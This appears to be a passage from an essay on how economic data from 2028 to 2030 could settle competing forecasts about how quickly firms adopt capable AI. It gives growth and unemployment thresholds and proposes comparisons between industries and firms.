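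National growth can test how fast firms adopt powerful AI only if AI becomes very capable first. If AI in 2030 is no better than in the slow scenario, weak growth would not be evidence of slow adoption. Researchers therefore need to establish what AI can do before looking at the economy, preferably by testing it on ordinary office tasks rather than benchmarks.

Suppose the tests show that AI can do most office work as cheaply and reliably as people. If growth from 2028 to 2030 still averaged below 3% and firms used AI for only a small part of the work it could do, that would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Growth above 5.5% would be strong evidence against them and against most of the economists, whose typical forecast gave such growth less than a 10% chance for 2025 to 2029 even under rapid progress. Unemployment above 8% without a financial crisis or other obvious cause would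 support Anthropic's staff over the economists.

Growth of about 4% would be the hardest result to interpret, because many forecasters expect roughly that from rapid AI progress, but a boom in building data centres could also produce it. Comparisons between industries and firms would then be more useful. If diffusion is fast, productivity should rise most in the industries that use AI most, and new firms built around AI should take business from older ones. If AI is also replacing junior staff, firms that adopt it should hire fewer young workers than similar firms that don't. The Danish researchers looked for this difference and didn't find it.
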